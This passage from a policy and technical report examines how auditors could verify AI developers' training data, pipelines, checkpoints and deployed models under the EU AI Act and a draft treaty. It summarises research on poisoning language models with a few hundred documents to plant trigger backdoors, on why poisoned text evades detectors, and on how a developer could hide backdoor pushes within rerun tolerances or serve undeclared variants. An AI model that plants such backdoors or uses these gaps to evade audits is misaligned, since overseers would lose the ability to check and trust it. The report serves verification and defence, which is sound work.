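The developer might also have a model turn the teacher's post into fifty questions and answers. The lineage of this synthetic data should name the model and version that wrote it, the instructions that model received and the text it worked from. It should also trace that model's own training data. Otherwise a developer could train one model on forbidden documents, have it paraphrase them, and train a second model on the paraphrases without any of the forbidden documents appearing in the second dataset.

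In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of another model, usually a stronger one. If the other model belongs to a competitor that prohibits this, the developer has good reason not to record it. The copied answers look much like any other text. The best cross-check is probably the competitor's record of who sent it millions of questions, because the developer can't edit that record.

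EU rules already require some disclosure here, through the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). A provider must name any model on the market that it used to generate training data. It must also describe in general terms the training data of any other models it used for this, including its own unreleased ones, where this is needed to stop providers from getting round the template's other sections. The template does not cover the use of AI to "clean or enrich" data. Its examples are minor, such as adding text descriptions to images, but a provider that had a model rephrase its entire web crawl might try to call that cleaning.

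### Which rules the data can verify

The easiest rule to check is that a developer must keep test questions out of the training data. A model's score means little if it has seen the questions. The auditor has the list of questions and can use a program to compare it with every document in the dataset. The program would find the teacher's post if her exam question is in the test. It could miss a translated or reworded question, and synthetic data contains a lot of reworded text. If the questions are secret, the auditor also has to run the comparison where the developer can't watch.

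Copyright and privacy duties depend more on lineage. A search of the dataset can find the teacher's post and her name, but it can't show whether the forum had opted out or whether she had asked the developer to delete her data before the training run.

To verify that a dataset excludes hazardous material, such as instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen, auditors need to search it and check the filtering records. They also need an agreed definition of hazardous material, since ordinary textbooks cover many of the steps. Even a perfect result shows only that the dataset lacks the material. The model may still piece together the hazardous knowledge from permitted texts, so someone has to test it too. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that an auditor who knows what a model learned from, such as texts on writing cyber exploits,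 can target her tests better.

The hardest thing to verify is that nobody planted data. An attacker, or the developer itself, may have added documents that teach the model a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The stranger's odd string of words under the teacher's post could be such a trigger, but the auditor has no list of triggers to search for.

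### Three degrees of access

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used for training. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for older models. The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026, and the maximum fine is the same as for refusing access to a model.

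The summary covers every stage of training, but not in much detail. It lists the top 10% of the domains that the provider crawled itself, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If the chemistry forum isn't listed, the teacher can ask the provider about it. The Commission recommends that the provider answer but doesn't require it. For the total amount of text, the provider ticks one of three boxes, and the middle box runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), a factor of 10,000. For data licensed from rightsholders, the provider states only that licences exist and what kinds of media they cover. It doesn't have to disclose the mix of sources.

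The Commission chose this level of detail to protect trade secrets, and the AI Office will not check whether particular works are in the dataset. Rightsholders can use the summary to find out which company to approach. An auditor could test it against the real dataset, for instance by counting the domains there and checking whether the provider left out a large one.

The AI Act's *Article 74* gives much deeper access. It entitles market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products against EU rules, to "full access" to the training, validation and testing datasets of high-risk AI systems, as far as their tasks require. High-risk systems include programs that rank job applicants. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers almost no systems yet because an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems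 and set their duties. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by purpose, and on 2 August 2028 for those connected with regulated products such as toys. Most systems already on the market on those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

If a company builds a recruitment tool on its own general-purpose model, "training data" could mean the few thousand examples it used to adapt the model or the trillions of words it used to train the model originally. The article covers datasets "used for the development of" the system, which favours the wider reading, but a provider would surely argue for the narrower one.

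The AI Office would have to argue the point, because the July amendment puts it in sole charge of most systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. It can seek the datasets through a simple request, which the provider may decline, or through a decision backed by fines. The amendment also lets it inspect premises in the EU, copy data, question staff and order a company to retain data. A retention order could prevent a developer from deleting its raw crawl before anyone asks to see it.

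These last powers don't appear limited to high-risk systems, so some may already be useful. Since 2 December 2026, for example, the Act has banned certain systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. One part of the legal test is whether a system's training makes such images a foreseeable result, and the training data would be obvious evidence.

The European Commission's position is weaker when it evaluates a general-purpose model itself, because the article of its implementing regulation that lists what it can access leaves out training data. However, the same article entitles it to all "elements" of the model that an evaluation needs. A court may have to settle whether a dataset is an element of a model.

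Article IV of the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty would go further than either EU rule. It would give the agency supervised access to all the data for any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before the run starts, with logs of that access and protections against copying. The agency could refuse the run if the access was insufficient. The run would count as approved if the agency didn't respond within 30 days, though the agency could extend that deadline.

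The agency could have nearly two billion documents to look at in 30 days. Engineers estimate the FLOP of a training run as about six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, and a common rule of thumb is to use 20 tokens per weight. At the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, this gives a model with about 91 billion weights trained on 1.8 trillion tokens, or 1.8 billion documents if the average document has 1,000 tokens.

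The review required by the clause also comes too early to cover some training data. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it produces during the run, after the agency has reviewed the data. The draft lets the agency monitor runs and ask for checkpoints, but a second review of the data after the run would cover these answers better. Supervision could also weaken later inspections. If the developer's staff can see the log, they learn what the auditors searched for and could avoid those words next time.

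### The sampling arithmetic

Auditors with full access still can't read everything, so they have to sample or search. Random sampling follows the same arithmetic as waiting for a model's rare dangerous answer. If a share f of the documents is bad, an auditor who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

random samples, which is very close to 3/f when f is small. The last column of the table assumes that she reads one document a minute.

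| Bad documents | Share | Random samples needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 100,000 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 500 hours |
| 250 in a billion | 1 in 4 million | 12 million | 200,000 hours |
| 250 in one source of 100,000 | 1 in 400 | 1,200 | 20 hours |

Random sampling works well for common faults, such as missing licence records, and badly for rare ones. To read 12 million documents within the treaty's 30 days, the agency would need more than 1,100 people working full time. An auditor who reads 30,000 documents and finds nothing wrong can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than one in 10,000 is bad. A dataset of a billion documents could still contain nearly 100,000 bad ones.

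An AI model could easily read 12 million documents, but it would also have to recognise the bad ones. If it detects only one in ten, the auditor needs a sample ten times as large. False alarms are a bigger problem. A model that wrongly flags one document in 10,000 would produce 1,200 false alarms in the sample, against about three real finds.

### Can 250 documents matter?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained half of the models, including all those of the two larger sizes, on about 20 tokens per weight, or 260 billion tokens for the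 largest. The other half were smaller models trained on half or twice as many tokens per weight. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably worse text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

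Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Whether the backdoor worked still depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. This backdoor is closer to what a regulator would worry about than one that makes a model produce gibberish.

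The study did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives realistic post-training, and in one of its experiments further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. A later paper, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), tested this in models of up to 4 billion weights that write computer commands. One of its two ways of writing the poisoned documents produced a backdoor that lasted through three stages of clean post-training at 1.7 and 4 billion weights, while the other produced a much weaker one. The poison barely affected ordinary behaviour. At 4 billion weights, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pre-training and the clean one 58.3%, so an auditor could not have detected the poisoning from these scores alone.

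However, the poison in that experiment made up 0.1% of the training data. If that is a share of documents, it would mean a million poisoned documents in a dataset of a billion, and a random sample of 3,000 would probably include at least one. No single experiment has yet shown that 250 documents in a huge dataset can plant a backdoor that survives post-training. A regulator shouldn't treat this as established, but it would be unwise to design an audit that works only if such an attack is impossible.

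### Searching instead of sampling

An auditor who suspects that someone has planted a few hundred documents needs a clue to find them. The random tokens in the gibberish experiment would be easy to find, since a program can flag text that language models rate as very improbable. Well-written poisoned text is harder to spot. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test in which 100 poisoned examples that looked like ordinary mathematics exercises were mixed with 5,040 harmless ones. The researchers tried three programs for detecting unusual text and a language model as judge, and set the cut-off to flag 2% of the examples. Most of the configurations caught none of the poisoned examples, while flagging 2% at random would have caught about two.

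Lineage is a better guide to finding bad documents than their text. If the records show that 100,000 documents came from a single unvetted contractor, and the 250 bad ones are among them, a random sample of 1,200 gives the auditor about a 95% chance of including at least one. She can also look for sources that grew suddenly just before the crawl, documents that bypassed a filter, or a small source that the developer repeated many times. The developer's contracts with its data suppliers help show whether the list of sources is complete.

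This works less well if the attacker spreads the poisoned text across many sites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies attackers who add text to other people's web pages, and traces that text through crawling and filtering into the trained model. Earlier work had concentrated on sources such as Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in one modern dataset. If the same kind of comment appears on thousands of unrelated forums, the source of each document looks respectable. The auditor then has to compare documents and look for phrases that recur on otherwise unrelated sites. She needs to run her own programs over the whole dataset to do this, so a reading room with a search box would not be enough.

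### Is the data shown the data used?

A dishonest developer doesn't need to hide anything in a billion documents. It can keep two datasets and show the auditor the clean one.

Hashes make it harder for a developer to replace training documents unnoticed. The developer can hash every document, combine the hashes into one fingerprint for the whole dataset, and give the fingerprint to the auditor before training starts. Replacing a document later would change the fingerprint. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends recording dataset hashes in a log that nobody can edit afterwards. This would suit the draft treaty well, because the agency isn't allowed to copy the data but could keep a fingerprint that reveals none of it.

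A fingerprint doesn't show that the model learned from that dataset, or only from it. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a simple trick in which the developer trains first on a private collection and then on the declared one. Every step of the declared training would be genuine, so an auditor also has to check the weights that training started from. A match between data and model also doesn't make the data safe. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), an early proposal to use hashes in this way, acknowledges that its method shows only that the developer used the data it provided.

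Tests for memorised text connect the data to the weights. A model predicts text it has just learned from slightly better than similar text it has never seen. Choi and colleagues measure the difference as

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the document,

where loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. In their experiments, mostly with models of up to a billion weights, memorisation peaked at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on a document and then faded. An auditor can take a small sample of the documents that the developer says it used between two checkpoints and look for the jump. If the developer skipped many of them, the jump will be missing from part of the sample.

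The test is much weaker at detecting undeclared additions to the training data. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) points out that evidence that the model learned the declared data does not rule out undeclared data alongside it. An auditor who suspects that the developer has planted a backdoor or used forbidden material is worried about such additions.

Choi and colleagues coined the term "proof of training data" for a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier of which data produced a given set of weights. The developer hands over a training transcript containing the data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The verifier runs the memorisation test, looks for odd jumps in the weights, and reruns a few stretches of training. A developer might try to fake a transcript by starting from weights close to the finished model, or by composing documents that push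 the weights in a chosen direction. To prevent this, the developer has to commit in advance to the random number that sets the starting weights and the order of the data.

The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the method resists every attack. They also acknowledge that the verifier must see the data and the weights, so the developer must trust the verifier with both. Any check that takes much less computation than repeating the whole run will also almost certainly miss a change of a few documents, such as a secret swap of 250 in a billion.

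Liu and Sharma try to catch such changes by recording every training step as it happens. A program running beside the training code takes a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after each step, hashes the documents used, and adds both to a signed chain in which each entry depends on the one before. It also repeats randomly chosen steps to check whether the declared documents produce the recorded change. An auditor can later check whether the developer used a particular document or left one out as promised. In tests on models of 100 million to 2 billion weights, the largest run took at most 1.19 times as long and used 1.11 times as much memory. Methods that replace the repeated steps with cryptographic proofs are still too slow for large models.

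How well this works depends on how many steps the developer falsifies. If the program repeats one step in a hundred, this check alone has a 1% chance of catching a developer that adds undeclared documents to a single step, and a 95% chance if the developer does so in 300 steps. Souly and colleagues found that an attack needs more poisoned documents when many of them share a step, perhaps because the model has to be trained on them in a number of separate steps. If so, the developer couldn't insert a backdoor by falsifying only one or two steps, which is when it would be least likely to be caught.

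The main weakness of the practical version is that the recording program runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the developer can't forge its behaviour or alter it unnoticed. That assumption may be reasonable for their intended purpose of checking the claims in research papers. Under a treaty, however, the developer might be a state laboratory with help from an intelligence service. Auditors would then want to repeat some of the steps in a data centre that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call such a facility "a tall order".

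## Training pipelines and checkpoints

To repeat a training step in a trusted data centre, auditors need the documents used in that step, the program that processed them, the program's settings and the exact state of the model just before the step. The program and settings are part of the training pipeline, and the state is in a checkpoint. Auditors can also learn a lot from the pipeline and checkpoints without repeating any training.

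### What the finished model can't show

Suppose a developer has promised not to train its models to break into computers, but its new coding model is good at it. The model may have learned the skill from security manuals on the web, or the developer may have deliberately trained the model to do it. The weights could look much the same either way, so an auditor has to find out how the developer produced them.

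The training code would show her whether the program loads data or runs a stage that the developer hasn't mentioned. For reinforcement learning, she also needs the reward functions, which score the model's attempts at a task, and the practice environments, which simulate the settings for those attempts, such as an office network. If a reward function gives a point for reading a file on a machine that the model has no password for, the developer trained the model to break into computers. Sometimes the reward function is another model that grades answers, in which case she also needs that model's weights and instructions.

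The order of the stages matters because later training can undo earlier training. A developer could truthfully report that it trained the model to refuse hacking requests, but leave out a later round of training on hacking tasks. Such omissions matter most in post-training, which sets much of a model's behaviour and takes little enough compute that a developer can make dozens of variants from one pre-trained model.

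Run logs list the steps with their dates, error measurements and restarts, so they should reveal the extra round. They are weak evidence on their own because a developer can forge them. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) faked training runs of small networks by replaying statistics from genuine training. None of the statistical detectors they tried could distinguish the fake runs from genuine ones.

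A checkpoint records the model at one moment in training. If the checkpoint from before a training stage fails at breaking into a test network and the one from after it succeeds, the model probably learned the skill during that stage. For an auditor to resume training from a checkpoint, the file must contain the weights, the running averages that the training program keeps for each weight, the position in the data and the state of the random number generator. A common training method keeps two averages per weight. For a model with 91 billion weights, about the largest that the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty would allow under the rule of thumb in the last section, the weights and averages come to 273 billion numbers, or 1.1 terabytes at four bytes each. Developers therefore delete most of their checkpoints unless a rule specifies which to keep.

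### Which documents to ask for

Appendix C of the proposal by Brundage and colleagues lists what auditors could request from a company. For the training pipeline, the list includes the model's architecture, the training procedures and settings, the reasons for design decisions, training run records, and the model's lineage, meaning the family of models it belongs to, with their checkpoint histories. Auditors would get both the version of the model that customers use and one with minimal safeguards. The list also includes approval emails, request tickets and decision logs. These may be the most revealing items, because an engineer usually has to give a reason when requesting, for example, 2,000 chips for a week.

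Reward functions and practice environments don't appear on the list by name. "Training procedures" arguably covers them, but an auditor should ask for them explicitly.

The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to record some of this in technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. Open-source models that pose no systemic risk are exempt. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, which fall well short of what an auditor would want.

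| Record | What it can show | What Annex XI requires |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Whether the developer ran a step it denies | A description of methods and design choices, but no code |
| Reward functions and practice environments | Which behaviour the developer rewarded | "What the model is designed to optimise for" |
| Order of stages | Whether later training could have undone safety training | A description of fine-tuning and alignment, only for models with systemic risk |
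| Run logs | Restarts, failures and abandoned attempts | Training time and total FLOP |
| Checkpoints | When an ability appeared | Not mentioned |
| Lineage | Which models share an ancestor | Not mentioned |

For high-risk systems, Annex IV requires somewhat more, including test reports dated and signed by the people responsible and a description of how each version relates to earlier ones. Most providers won't need to produce this documentation before December 2027, because of the postponement in July.

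### When a regulator can read the source code

Under Article 74 of the AI Act, a market surveillance authority can access a high-risk system's source code only if it makes a reasoned request and meets two conditions. It must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks it can do with the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

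The second condition gives a provider an incentive to hand over its documents slowly, so that the authority never exhausts them. An authority that faces this should rely on the word "insufficient", which doesn't require it to wait for every document. The provider could also dispute which code the authority may inspect. Article 74 refers to the source code "of the high-risk AI system", and a company might say that this means the program that ranks job applicants and not the program that trained it, a reading that would exclude most of the pipeline.

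The European Commission faces neither condition when it asks for the source code of a general-purpose model under Article 92.

Even complete code shows an auditor only what the program would do if run, and the developer may have run a different version. To connect the code with the model, the auditor needs either to rerun the code or to find its hash in a log that the developer can't edit later.

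### Reporting a run under the draft treaty

Article IV of the draft treaty would give the agency the code much earlier, because a state would have to submit "all training code" and an estimate of the total FLOP when it reports a planned run. The draft should also name reward models, practice environments and instructions to human raters, because a developer could say these are not code.

The agency would approve a set of small changes in advance, and the state would report each one when the developer made it. Some flexibility is essential because problems can arise during training. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) describes large runs that last for weeks on rapidly changing software, where bugs and hardware faults can silently corrupt the computation and be discovered much later. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that, about 2,000 steps into training a model of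 1.6 billion weights, the gradients in the first part of the model grew out of control. The engineers ruled out five suspected causes before they traced the problem to the way the program rounded weights, and then they rewrote that part of the program.

Nobody could have listed that fix in advance. The draft doesn't define a small change or say what a developer should do when it needs a change that isn't on the list. A sensible rule would make the developer save a checkpoint, submit the altered code and wait for a quick decision. Developers also sometimes restart from an earlier checkpoint, which leaves an abandoned branch of the run. The agency should ask about these branches, because the last checkpoint of one may be a usable model.

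The agency could request checkpoints, including the final model, but the draft doesn't say which ones the developer must keep. Donaghy and colleagues released a checkpoint for every 100 training steps of 4.7 million tokens each. At that rate, a run at the treaty's upper limit would produce about 3,800 full checkpoints, or 4.2 petabytes. Keeping one in ten would be much more practical and would still let the agency see when an ability appeared.

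If monitoring showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency could pause a run, or a whole class of runs, until it considered them safe. But a checkpoint from the middle of pre-training hasn't learned to follow instructions, so it may do badly on a test of skills that a little post-training would bring out. The agency would have to do that post-training itself before it could rely on the result. The draft also sets no standard for imposing or lifting a pause.

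Post-training could escape the reporting rule. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no report, so a developer could train a 91-billion-weight model on another 18 billion tokens without reporting it, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. Few developers need that much to change how a model behaves. The draft sets separate limits for post-training and the original run, which supports the developer if the agency argues that post-training is part of the original run. A better rule would require a report of any further training, whatever its size, on a model whose original run was reportable.

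### How to rerun a segment

Scher and Thiergart trace the idea of rerunning part of a declared job to papers by Jia and colleagues (2021), Shavit (2023), and Choi and colleagues (2023). In the 2021 scheme, called proof-of-learning, the developer logs its checkpoints and the data it used between them, and a verifier reruns the training between some of those checkpoints. Nguyen and colleagues recount that later researchers constructed logs that passed this check and took less computation to produce than honest training. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes training transcripts and code reviews in its plan for inspecting developers.

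Newer schemes make the developer commit itself before it knows what the verifier will check. In outline, they work like this:

1. Before training, the developer fixes the code, settings, data order and seed, and gives the verifier their hashes.
2. During training, it saves a checkpoint at the end of each segment, for example every 1,000 steps, and hands over a hash of each one.
3. Once the hashes are in, the verifier picks segments using a random number that nobody could have known earlier.
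4. The developer supplies the checkpoints at the start and end of each chosen segment, and the verifier checks them against the hashes.
5. The verifier loads the starting checkpoint and runs the declared code on the declared data.
6. It compares the result with the developer's checkpoint for the end of the segment.

The first checkpoint must match the declared starting weights, each later segment must start from the checkpoint that ended the previous one, and the last checkpoint must match the finished model. Without these links, a developer could show the verifier a genuine training run of a different model.

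The chance of catching a faked segment is calculated the same way as when sampling documents. If one segment in ten is fake, 30 reruns give a 96% chance of finding at least one. This holds only if the developer can't tell when the checks are over. If the verifier promises 30 reruns and announces each one during training, the developer can wait for the thirtieth and fake segments after it.

The trusted data centre wouldn't have to be large. One per cent of a 10²⁴-FLOP run is 10²² FLOP, which 100 H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed could do in about three days. The difficulty is finding a site where one government would load its best model's checkpoints and another would trust the result.

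### Why honest reruns disagree

The verifier has to use the same random numbers as the developer. Computers generate them with a formula that starts from a number called the seed. Knowing the seed isn't always enough, because an ordinary processor, an Nvidia chip and an Apple chip each produce a different sequence from the same seed, according to Donaghy and colleagues. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* guide distinguishes between training with a fixed seed, which adds little overhead, and bitwise-deterministic training, in which every digit comes out the same.

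Rounding causes most of the remaining differences. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and after the second 4 it still has 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers at a time, and the order affects the last digits in the same way.

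Different chips and software versions add numbers in different orders, which can change the result. Even one chip can give two answers to the same sum, because in some programs thousands of small units each add to a shared total when they finish. The order in which they finish can depend on the chip's temperature or how busy its memory is. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) cites earlier measurements on an H100 in which two common operations varied by up to about five millionths from run to run, and uses them to argue that a specification can't require identical digits from such programs.

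Differences this small can grow over thousands of steps, so verifiers rerun short segments, starting each from the developer's checkpoint. They also have to accept a result that is close enough to the developer's.

### What a cheat could hide in the tolerance

A tolerance gives a dishonest developer room to push the weights slightly towards, for instance, a backdoor. If the verifier accepts any difference up to ε per segment, deliberate pushes in the same direction add up to εn over n segments, while rounding errors point in random directions and partly cancel out, adding up to about ε√n. Over 10,000 segments, that is 10,000ε for the dishonest developer and about 100ε for an honest one. The verifier doesn't see the total, since each rerun starts from a checkpoint that already contains all the earlier pushes.

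This is a simplified picture, because training can amplify or cancel a push, but it shows why the size and shape of the tolerance matter. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried to base the tolerance on evidence. They ran honest training on ten types of chip, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, and measured how much the gradients differed. They used gradients because the training program often scales or limits its updates, so a deviation can look smaller in the weights. They also compared the whole spread of differences, since a single average could hide a large push on a few weights. For their attack tests, they tripled the measured limits.

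The method caught every developer that skipped part of a batch, used out-of-date updates, computed with fewer digits or tampered with the data. In a harder test, an attacker who knew the limits stayed within them while trying to change particular answers, but never succeeded. Each of the older methods that Su and colleagues tested, including proof-of-learning and the memorisation test, failed in at least one setting.

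These results come from models much smaller than those a regulator would care about. The largest language model had 4 billion weights, and the experiments trained at most about a billion of them. Su and colleagues did not consider attacks aimed directly at the training program's running averages. They also assume that somebody honest sets the limits. Under a treaty, rival states would have to agree on who sets them, and each would have a reason to want looser limits for its own laboratories.

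A strict tolerance creates the opposite problem. Before they tripled the limits, up to 0.43% of honest steps failed. If the verifier checks 100 steps at that rate, the chance of at least one failure by an honest developer is about

1 − (1 − 0.0043)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 35%.

A silent hardware fault of the kind Zhou and colleagues describe could also make an honestly reported segment fail. After one failure, auditors should therefore rerun the segment a second time on other machines and ask the engineers about it before anyone accuses a state of breaking a treaty.

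### How close exact reruns are

A verifier could work without a tolerance if both sides got exactly the same digits. Donaghy and colleagues have shown that this is possible for pre-training. They wrote their own library of operations, which adds numbers in the same order on every machine and calculates each random number from the seed and that number's position. Their program also feeds in the documents in the same order regardless of how many chips are used. Anyone with a suitable home computer can rerun any step of OPEN-1B's training and get an identical result, even though the original run used 48 H100s.

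Training took about five times as long as it would have with well-optimised ordinary software. Because of this slowdown and limited resources, the team trained OPEN-1B on only about a tenth as much data as a comparable model, and it did worse on standard tests.

Matching digits are much easier to get if the verifier uses the same kind of chip and the same software. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes deterministic programs for pre-training, post-training and everyday use, with little loss of speed. DeepSeek wanted them for its own reasons, such as finding bugs. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) cites an Nvidia technical post from October 2026 on bitwise-deterministic pre-training at scale. Determinism still slows some operations considerably, and *Kernel Contracts* cites a slowdown of up to 37.9% for one of them. According to *Taming Bitwise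 Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the deterministic mode of PyTorch, a widely used training program, guarantees matching results only within one release on one platform. The verifier would therefore need an archive of old software as well as the right chips.

Reinforcement learning is harder to rerun because the model writes its own training data. A tiny rounding difference can change one word of an answer, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrates a run on a 1.7-billion-weight model in which the program that writes the answers and the program that learns from them agree to the last digit. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem". For larger models, the developer could record every answer and score, and a verifier could rerun the weight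 updates from those records. The verifier would then check a sample of the answers against the declared model and a sample of the scores against the declared reward function. If a practice environment includes live web pages, the developer has to record those as well.

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed proof of training as needing more research. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that rules on data-centre computation could not yet be verified, but could be after about five years of serious effort. The numerical part of verification looks closer than that, at least for pre-training. A regulator could reasonably require deterministic training now for any run it intends to check, and accept a tolerance only where the developer shows that exact matching is impractical.

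Exact reruns still have two limits. First, a verifier who repeats 1% of the steps has a 1% chance of checking any particular step, however exactly the results match. Donaghy and colleagues' solution is to divide the whole run among volunteers, which works only for a model whose details don't need to be kept secret. Second, if the poisoned documents were part of the declared data, the rerun will reproduce the backdoor exactly.

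### One model with two hashes

A rerun can show that a developer trained a certain file as declared, but the auditor must also confirm that the developer tested and deployed that same file. If the approved file and the one on the company's servers have the same hash, they are identical. The auditor learns very little from a mismatch, because saving the same weights in another file format can change the hash.

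Compression is the hard case because it is legitimate and nearly universal. A developer may train with 16 bits per weight and then round each weight to 4 bits so that the model runs faster on fewer chips. This shrinks the file for a model with 91 billion weights from 182 to about 46 gigabytes. The compressed model gives almost the same answers, but its hash is unrelated to the original's.

The auditor can link the two files by repeating the compression. The developer gives her the approved weights, the compression program, its settings and any sample text the program used to choose the rounding. She runs the program, and if it is deterministic and the deployed file came from the approved weights, her file will have the same hash as the deployed one. This is far less work than rerunning any training. A match proves where the file came from, but not that compression left the dangerous behaviour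 unchanged, and a developer might deliberately tune the original so that a flaw appears only after rounding. The required safety tests should therefore be run on the compressed file too, or only on that file if it is the one customers will use.

A matching hash can also mislead. Developers often fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small extra file that changes the model's behaviour while the main file stays the same. An auditor who found the approved hash on the server could miss the adapter. The record of an approved version therefore has to cover everything that shapes the answers, including adapters, standing instructions and the router, the program that decides which model receives a request. Donaghy and colleagues cite an Anthropic help page on why Claude switched models during a conversation with Fable 5. The name a customer sees may stand for several models, each of which needs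 its own entry.

### Checking what the servers run

The auditor also has to establish that the model file she inspected is the one customers are using. She can ask the deployed model and the approved model the same questions, but different answers do not by themselves prove that the models differ. The same model, prompt and software can give different answers on different chips, as Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*.

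In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026), who works at MIRI, uses those rounding differences as evidence. He found that a model's internal numbers can be reproduced exactly on ordinary software if the operator records five things: the chip type, the weights in their compressed form, how the model is divided among chips, the software versions, and the number of requests processed together. An emulator running on ordinary processors predicted the results of four types of Nvidia chip. In one test, it matched all 71 million numbers compared.

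Changing the compression format altered the numbers more than changing the chip did, so a developer that secretly served a more heavily compressed version would probably be caught. Instead of storing all the numbers, the developer can keep a hash of a few from the model's last layer for each request, and the auditor can recompute a sample. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 samples give a 96% chance of finding one, and Cankaya's figures imply that at least 30 server processors could recompute those samples in a day.

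The method covers models in use, not training, and it failed for one of the tested models because that model's compressed format used unordered addition. It also checks only the requests that the developer reports. An auditor can partly work around this limit by opening ordinary customer accounts and sending questions from them. Weeks later, she asks for the records of those requests and recomputes the answers. The developer can't prepare for this unless it can recognise her accounts. If it can, it could send her requests to the approved model and everyone else's to another.

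Protected hardware could more directly link the model that was evaluated to the one deployed. Scher and Thiergart suggest running both the evaluation and the deployed model in secure enclaves and checking that the code and weights match. They warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

### Looking for undeclared variants

All these methods start from a version that the developer has declared. To find an undeclared version, the auditor can begin with a register that lists each model's parent, its hash and the step that produced it. She then compares the register with records the company needs for its daily work, such as storage inventories, the router's list of models and requests for computing time. A 182-gigabyte file that appears in the inventory but not in the register needs an explanation. So does a gap in the numbering of checkpoints, or a stretch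 of chip time that no declared run accounts for.

An auditor who finds an unknown model file can use its weights to trace its origin. Nguyen and colleagues note that two training runs that start from different random weights end up with different weights even when everything else is the same. A model whose weights closely match those of an approved model is therefore almost certainly related to it, and the size and location of the differences may suggest how the developer changed it. A developer can disguise the relationship by rearranging parts of the network without changing its answers, but software can often undo this.

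A distilled model is harder to trace because its weights are new, so comparing files will not reveal where it came from. The auditor would have to find the run that trained it, or someone who worked on it. A compressed variant that somebody copied to a memory stick and runs on undeclared machines will not appear in the company's inventories.

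## Evaluation records and release decisions

Once an auditor knows which model file customers are using, she can ask what the developer learned from testing that model and what it did with the results. Developers usually publish the results as a score. A score such as "The model solved 12% of our biological weapons questions" is ambiguous, because a developer could truthfully report it for a weak model, a strong model tested without web access, or the lowest-scoring of many test runs.

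### What an evaluation record contains

An evaluation record is everything an outsider would need to repeat a test and judge whether it was a good one. For a test of 100 questions about laboratory work, it would contain:

- the model version, including the hash of the file, the standing instructions and the state of the safety filters
- the prompts, word for word
- the tools the model could use, and any limit on how long it could work
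- the number of attempts at each question
- the scoring rules, and the person or model that applied them
- full transcripts, with the model's written reasoning and every use of a tool
- the runs that the developer threw out, with the reason for each and the time of the decision

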